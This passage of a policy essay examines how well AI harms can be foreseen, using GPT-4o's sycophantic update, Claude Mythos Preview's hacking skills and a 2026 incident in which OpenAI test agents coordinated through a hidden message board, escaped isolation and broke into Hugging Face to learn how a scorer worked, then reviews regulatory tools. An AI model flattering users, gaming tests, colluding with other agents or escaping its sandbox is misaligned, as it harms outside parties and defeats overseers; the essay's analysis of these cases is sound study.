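OpenAI did test the combined model, and the automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but their main concern was its tone and style, and no one explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than these vague doubts.

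The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval, which the test then measured again. A model that has learned to please people will do well on such a test whether or not its advice is good. The company's safety tests could not make up for this, since the ones that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, and this problem arose in ordinary use.

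By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This was a new version of a locked model, not adaptive learning in the strict sense, because GPT-4o's weights did not change with each conversation. But users' reactions shaped the new version, as they do in Cursor's five-hour cycle. Opacity also contributed, since nobody could tell from inspecting the new weights that the model would tend to flatter users.

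The sycophancy was foreseeable. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it, and staff had discussed the risk for some time, but the tests before release did not cover it. A simple test would be to show the model a weak business plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare the verdicts. It was harder to foresee how much damage sycophancy could do. OpenAI says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had even a year earlier.

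### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic found Mythos Preview's hacking ability in its own tests and kept the model from general release, so in one respect its assessment worked. That leaves open how much of this ability anyone could have expected before the model existed.

Anthropic reports that it saw signs of very strong general abilities during training. For the first time, it held a 24-hour review of the model's alignment before letting staff use an early version widely, from 24 February. The review missed the most concerning behaviours, which appeared only later, in monitored use inside the company, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Long sessions with network access had been hard to test beforehand.

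Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company assesses severe risks, did not require it to restrict the model. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most worried about the model's ability to turn software flaws into complete attacks.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that, according to Anthropic, the company did not train the model on security tasks, and its security skills came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. If so, these skills are an emergent capability, and any developer that makes its models better at programming should expect them to get better at hacking too.

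The AI researcher Beren, who admits having no inside information, suspects that Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train the model directly on cyberattacks. Hacking suits that method because there is plenty of software to practise on, and checking that an attack worked is far easier than devising one. Anthropic also had test environments from its safety work that it could have reused for training. Beren's main evidence is that the model improved enormously at hacking, substantially at programming and less at most other things. Beren argues that general progress would have spread the gains more evenly.

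Results from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) make that last argument less convincing. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16. Yet Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished it. Moderate gains on each step can produce such a jump, as in the ten-step attack described earlier, so a spike in hacking scores can occur without special training, though it doesn't rule such training out. Someone with access to Anthropic's training records could settle whether Mythos Preview had any.

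AISI judged the model a step up in a field where progress was already fast. IAPS, a policy institute, likewise points out in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that models had shown sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025, with a notable jump when Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. It was therefore easy to predict that models would get better at hacking, but hard to predict how quickly, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* shows. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 8 months. By February it had revised this to 4.7 months, which raises the growth over a year from 2.8 times to 5.9 times. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, although AISI could not measure by how much, because its longest tasks had become too easy for them.

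AISI's first results also went out of date within weeks. About a month later, it reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model finished the company attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. The newer checkpoint also finished a second simulation, which the earlier one had never completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. The improvement on the company attack could be luck, since two equally good checkpoints would differ that much in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combines about fifteen tests, also finds the newer checkpoint much stronger. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic gave its partners the newer checkpoint on 7 April, so AISI's first results understated the capabilities of the model those partners were using.

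Epoch AI puts the newer checkpoint about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in developing attacks, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. It is much less sure about progress in finding flaws. Anthropic's partners reported far more flaws than usual in April and May, but they also had up to $100 million of free usage for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, which has been heavily checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

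A forecast that is wrong by seven months would matter less to a regulator if it came with a wide margin of error. People could foresee such a model without knowing when it would arrive, and AISI's own revision in February was a reason to expect it sooner.

### The Hugging Face break-in, July 2026

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. To learn what the models could do, OpenAI used weaker safeguards than in its products. It relied on isolation instead, and intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another.

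Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for each other on a shared internal service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. According to KQED, Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its tests.

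OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method, so they looked for a way to fool it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

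Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face described the intrusion as an attempt to get answers to the test. METR's explanation is more specific and draws on about 1,300 records of the agents' reasoning and actions, though the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The difference matters for prevention because a security team that expected agents to steal answers would guard the answers, which these agents already had.

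The agents shared discoveries and divided the work, so no single agent had to be capable of all this. This fits Wisakanto's broad sense of emergent behaviour, as behaviour that arises from interaction. Training probably contributed. OpenAI found that one training run had rewarded agents for increasingly elaborate cheating, and it believes that agents trained to cooperate through permitted tools went on to cooperate without them. METR's investigators did not examine training, so this explanation relies on OpenAI's account. METR now wants independent investigators to examine such causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

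OpenAI had several warnings:

- On 12 May, an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file.
- In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity brought down the shared service. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had set up a new one.

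According to OpenAI, the people who led the response in July did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Those who had seen the behaviour worked in a different part of the company from those who decided what to do about it.

In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and public nuisance. These are state-law claims, so the AI Act's research exemption does not affect them. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In the next paragraph, Bonta writes that the models "do not behave predictably".

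These two statements are compatible, though they may look contradictory. A zookeeper can't predict when or how a tiger will try to escape, which is a reason to build a stronger fence. OpenAI had isolated its agents, so it evidently considered that they might do something harmful outside the test.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This is a better answer to the charge that OpenAI was unusually careless than to the charge that the harm was foreseeable, since a problem that every lab has is easier to anticipate. A stronger defence is that Anthropic and Meta did not disclose until the weeks after the attack that their own models had hacked real systems, so OpenAI could not have learned from those disclosures in June.

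OpenAI has conceded that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The case that the harm was foreseeable is much stronger for late June than for early May, because by late June OpenAI had direct evidence that its agents were communicating and getting out. It would still have been hard to predict that 700 of them would cooperate against another company, but OpenAI could have paused the test without predicting that.

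### Selection and hindsight

Cases like these attract attention because something went wrong or took people by surprise, so they can't show how often prediction fails. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year, and most of them are forgotten. The report on a bad update would read the same whether one update in five causes serious trouble or one in five hundred. XiaoIce was also a chatbot released to millions of people, but writers usually mention it only as a contrast to Tay.

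Companies narrow the selection further by choosing what to disclose. According to Xinhua, Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. If so, the public cases were at most about a third of the total, and companies have little reason to publish the most embarrassing ones first. Even the independent report on Hugging Face depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI could remove confidential material, although METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. The investigators also admit that, when editing the report, they considered the risk of deterring other companies from inviting outsiders in.

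Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The Loop called Tay's failure predictable after Tay had failed. OpenAI found that cheating had risen during training by rechecking old records with monitors it had improved using lessons from the incident, so the trend is much clearer now than it was in June.

The GPT-4o testers' doubts illustrate how to correct for this. Suppose OpenAI tests 20 updates, one of them harmful, and testers feel that something is slightly off in the harmful one and in 6 of the 19 harmless ones. An update that raises such a doubt then has a one-in-seven chance of being harmful. That may justify a delay, but it is a much weaker warning than it seems once people know which update went wrong. Likewise, to judge fairly whether the staff on call should have stopped the evaluation after the alert of 27 June, a court would need to know how many similar alerts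 had been false alarms.

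## Regulatory practice: governing with less reliance on prediction

Regulators can act before they know exactly what will go wrong, just as OpenAI could have paused its hacking test. They can approve some changes in advance, watch a system in use, have outsiders check a developer's claims, or limit the damage any fault could do. American medical device regulators have the most experience of approving changes in advance.

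### Change control plans in the United States

A manufacturer normally has to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before changing a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety. For software that improves with new data, this means either repeated applications or a model that never changes. A predetermined change control plan avoids both. The manufacturer describes future changes in its application, and the FDA authorises them along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again if the device remains safe and effective, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains.

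The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts:

- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it against pass marks set beforehand, and releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of how the tests will control the risks

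In the December 2024 version of its guidance, the FDA gives the example of a monitor that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that the monitor still detects almost as many emergencies as the original device. Suppose the original detects 90% of emergencies and the plan allows this rate to fall to 87%. If the retrained model detects 900 of 1,000 emergencies in a test, the margin of error is about 1.9 points, so the true rate is very probably above 88% and the update passes. If it detects 180 of 200, the detection rate is still 90%, but the margin is 4.2 points. The true rate could be below 87%, so the manufacturer can't release the update without more data. Comparing every update with the original device also stops small losses from adding up unnoticed.

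In a second version of the example, retraining leaves the alarm's accuracy unchanged, but the model can now also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this emergent capability but has to submit a new application, because the plan did not mention prediction or say how to test it.

The FDA is also strict about methods. In another example, a manufacturer makes a planned change to software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its plan. The manufacturer probably needs to submit a new application in this case too. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the FDA can seize the device or seek an injunction.

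Manufacturers may propose automatic, or even continuous, updates, and updates that differ between hospitals. But the FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, which rules out open-ended learning. It also considers most changes to a device's indications for use (the conditions and patients it is meant for) too difficult to assess in advance. A manufacturer with a plan will measure how well the retrained model performs, so it doesn't have to predict that, but it still has to foresee what kind of change it will want and what could go wrong.

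*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a scarring lung disease, was updated under a plan. The new version had to meet the original targets for overall accuracy and do no worse than the previous version in patient subgroups. If the developers compare each later update only with the version before it, small losses in a subgroup could accumulate.

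Few manufacturers use these plans. In *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, Eglovitch (2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found them for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) counted 28 among the 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. The two counts are hard to reconcile because together they leave only 15 plans for 2023 and 2025 combined. The researchers probably identified devices or plans differently. On either count, at least five devices in six had no plan.

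Dabek and colleagues call this a missed opportunity and think manufacturers face barriers nobody has yet identified. The best argument for the plans is that freezing a model has drawbacks too. For example, more than 100 organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model years after a better version came out. But the number of plans is not a measure of whether they keep patients safe. To find that out, researchers would have to compare how devices with and without plans perform over several years.

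The protocol also depends on who judges the tests. Some developers now use language models to grade medical AI and choose between updates. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance on plans sets no standard for validating these models as judges, and proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any update selected this way. This would guard against the problem OpenAI had with GPT-4o, when it trained a model partly on users' approval and then used the same signal to test it.

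### The European exemption for planned changes

Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that has been substantially modified needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If the system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance are exempt. According to Recital 128, the initial assessment must also have covered those changes.

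*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider has to describe these changes. "Accuracy may change as the model learns" would cover almost anything, whereas "the model will detect between 88% and 94% of cases" would give an inspector something to check. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that providers therefore have a strategic choice about how broadly to define the first assessment. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and the members that supported or advised on the paper's series include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from lenient rules on updates.

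CERRE's main example is a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses the system to consider existing staff for promotion, gives it attendance records and adds video analysis, the retailer has probably made a substantial modification. Other changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the model on the past year's applications or adjust the scoring through the vendor's own settings page, or the vendor might replace the underlying language model. Retraining and adjusting the scoring look like maintenance, but any of the three changes could affect how the system treats women or older applicants.

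A change to one system can also affect another. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to monitor them for deterioration afterwards. The second system sounds an alarm sooner for patients whom the first rated as high-risk. The first system's provider then releases an update, within its plan, that makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. This changes which patients count as high-risk, so the alarm system receives a mix of scores that nobody validated it on. The alarm system may perform worse even though no one has changed it, and perhaps neither provider will need a new assessment.

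CERRE wants most routine updates to remain exempt, but suggests that regulators could periodically check whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one. Such a check could catch a slow decline that no single comparison reveals. It would work less well for general-purpose systems, because they usually have no initial assessment for a specific use as a baseline. An AI agent might start doing high-risk work, such as sorting job applicants, without anyone deciding to use it for that.

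Unlike the AI Act, EU medical device law has no exemption for planned learning. Manufacturers must report any change that may affect safety or performance to a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies devices. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* explains that joint guidance from two EU advisory groups recommends applying the AI Act's exemption to devices as well. But the guidance isn't binding, and the law firm expects many notified bodies to be cautious, because a body that follows it could later face claims that it should have assessed the change.

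Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, report that a pending reform would add change control plans to device law. They welcome this but object that manufacturers of innovative devices often can't anticipate the changes they will want. One of them works for Philips, a device maker with a commercial interest in flexible rules, but the objection follows from how the plans work. The AI Act's high-risk duties won't apply to medical devices until August 2028, so there is no evidence yet of how well the European exemption works.

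### A different model for every user

Change control plans are designed for manufacturers that produce each new version and can test it before release. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, considers what would happen if models kept learning separately from each user, so that there were at least as many models as users. A laboratory might gradually teach its copy enough biology to help build a weapon, and another user might weaken the safeguards by accident. An audit before release would not cover any of these copies, and the compute used in the original training would become a less reliable indicator of their capabilities.

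Responsibility would also become harder to assign. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that carefully removes racial bias from a model, a software firm that adapts it for insurance, and an insurance agent whose daily use unintentionally makes it discriminate. The agent knows least about how to detect the change, and the developer, which has the expertise, no longer controls the model. Rules aimed at a developer's general conduct instead of at particular models have the same weakness, because the important changes happen after the developer's work is done.

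This is a warning about a possible future, and Wilf-Townsend acknowledges that such learning may be harmless or never arrive. Cursor trains its coding model on live use, but it does so centrally and can test each checkpoint before users receive it. If copies do start learning separately, regulators could inspect a random sample. By the rule of three, if they found nothing dangerous in 300 copies, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are dangerous. Among a million users, that could still mean 10,000 dangerous copies. Closer monitoring would find more of them, but someone would have to examine what individuals had taught their models, which would intrude on their privacy.

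### Monitoring and incident reports

Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 72 will require providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. This post-market monitoring is valuable because it can reveal faults nobody predicted, as when Cursor's monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits.

For high-risk systems that continue to learn, Article 15(4) also requires providers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will feed back into later inputs. For example, a hiring model that learns only from people it recommended gets no data showing which of its rejections were mistakes. An employer could break this loop by interviewing a small random sample of rejected applicants. The duty doesn't cover locked models, although their predictions can also influence outcomes, as in the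 earlier lender example.

Monitoring may also detect a harm only after many people have suffered it. Suppose a hiring model invites 20% of men to interview but, because of a bias, only 17% of equally qualified women. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level, an analyst needs records of about 2,600 women and as many men. By then the model has wrongly turned away about 78 women. An employer with 200 applicants a year would need 26 years to collect enough data. The model's provider could collect it much faster by pooling records from many employers, which is a good reason to place the duty to monitor on providers.

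Incident reports cover failures that are more sudden. Article 73 of the AI Act normally allows 15 days to report an incident, but two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. The best argument for these duties is that companies can learn from each other's accidents. Earlier reports of the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models, for instance, might have led OpenAI to take its own warnings more seriously.

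Companies can report only what they notice and what the law counts as an incident. California found that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet its threshold. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, points out that the FDA's adverse event database can't capture a gradual decline in a model's performance, because that isn't a reportable event. If a sepsis model went from detecting 60% of cases to 50%, a hospital with 400 cases a year would miss 40 more, and each one would look like an ordinary missed diagnosis.

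Even incidents that a company has noticed may stay private. California alleges that OpenAI kept most of its losses of control during testing from the public, but the law may not have required OpenAI to report them.

### Checking a developer's own forecast

Regulators who rely on a developer's risk assessment can ask someone else to examine it. On 20 October 2026, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, or pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A more capable model would therefore remove the main reason for the reassurance.

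METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Suppose an outsider thinks, before reading such a report, that there is a 20% chance the risk is high. If the developer, using its methods, would conclude that the risk is low 95% of the time when it is low and 80% of the time when it is high, that conclusion reduces the outsider's estimate only to about 17%. To judge how much to trust a reassuring report, a regulator needs to know how often the same methods miss real problems. One way to find out is to plant faults in a model, as researchers do in auditing games.

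The review also shows why access to unpublished evidence matters. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But outside reviewers have no better way than the developer to predict how a future model will behave, so they can expose an overconfident forecast more easily than they can produce a reliable one.

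### Reducing exposure and vulnerability

In *AI-Related Risk* (2024), Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati borrow a method from disaster planning that divides risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The hazard is the source of harm, such as a volcanic eruption. Exposure is who and what the eruption could reach. Vulnerability is how badly they would suffer, which depends on factors such as shelters and evacuation plans. Nobody can prevent an eruption, but governments can reduce exposure by refusing permission to build near the volcano.

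The components vary from one AI system to another. Zanotti and colleagues regard a video recommender as a small hazard for each user but a large risk overall, because it reaches so many people. A social robot in a care home reaches few people, and its mistakes are mostly social, but its users may be unusually vulnerable.

Limiting the number of users is useful when the hazard is unknown. In the simplest model, expected harm is the chance that a system harms each user, multiplied by the number of users and the severity of the injury. A regulator who doesn't know that chance can still halve the expected harm by halving the number of users. This reasoning fails if harm doesn't grow in proportion to the number of users. For instance, if a model can help to make a biological weapon, one malicious user may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

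Anthropic reduced exposure by giving only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. The partners reduced vulnerability by using the model to look for software flaws so that people could repair them. Such repairs also protect against human hackers and other companies' models. Similarly, Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack by OpenAI's agents on its own, even though OpenAI had not predicted it. But these measures put much of the cost on people who did not create the danger, and small organisations may be unable to pay for strong defences.

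### Staged release

A staged release limits exposure at first and expands it if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a chatbot has a fault that seriously harms one user in 100,000. Releasing it to 500 million people at once would harm about 5,000 of them. Releasing it to 1% of them first would harm about 50, which may be enough for someone to notice the fault. But if the fault harms only one user in ten million, there is a 61% chance that nobody in the first group will be harmed. A wider release would then harm about 50 people before anyone knew of the fault.

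Zanotti and colleagues acknowledge that some risks appear only when large numbers of people use a system. A trial at one bank would not reveal that twenty banks' trading models will all sell the same shares at once. A larger, less controlled trial is more like real use but can do more harm. The choice of early users also matters, because trusted partners rarely try to make a model misbehave. Delay makes everyone else wait for a useful product and gives early users an advantage over their competitors. Staged release also achieves little for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall it.

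### Precaution

Under the precautionary principle, governments may act against a serious threat before the evidence is conclusive. The Rio Declaration (1992), a United Nations statement on the environment, applies it to threats of serious or irreversible damage. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong version of the principle gives no guidance, because inaction and regulation both carry risks. Withholding a medical AI system, for example, may lead to deaths that the system could have prevented.

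A more modest version takes account of whether the decision is reversible. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model will cause £1 billion of damage, and six more months of testing would cost £20 million in lost benefits and have a 60% chance of revealing the fault. If nobody can withdraw the model after release, testing prevents an expected £30 million of damage (0.05 × 0.6 × £1 billion) and is worth the delay. If the developer can withdraw the model after a tenth of the damage, testing prevents only an expected £3 million, and the developer should release the model without the extra testing. This supports stricter rules for open-weight models than for models kept on a company's own servers.

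The calculation still needs a rough probability. If the chance of damage were 1%, the irreversible release would also be worth making, because testing would prevent only £6 million of damage. A regulator taking a precautionary approach can act on weaker evidence than a normal risk assessment requires, but it still needs some reason to take a threat seriously, because otherwise it could justify banning anything.

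### Liability

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, so a regulator doesn't have to foresee the harm. It also gives the company a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has listed. Liability works badly for very large harms, though. If a company worth £2 billion creates a 1% chance of £50 billion in damage, the expected harm is £500 million, but the company expects to lose only £20 million because it can't pay more than it owns. Compulsory insurance could cover part of the gap, although insurers would need some estimate of the risk to set a price. Liability also does little for people who don't know that an AI system has harmed them, such as the women in the hiring example.

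The legal standard determines how much liability depends on prediction. In a negligence claim, the injured person generally has to show that the harm was foreseeable and that the defendant took too little care. Strict liability doesn't require proof of carelessness. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to defective software, including AI, and member states must bring the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Under the directive, courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after release.

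Even under the directive, a manufacturer can generally escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Member states may restrict this defence. Where they keep it, people harmed by the least predictable faults may receive no compensation.
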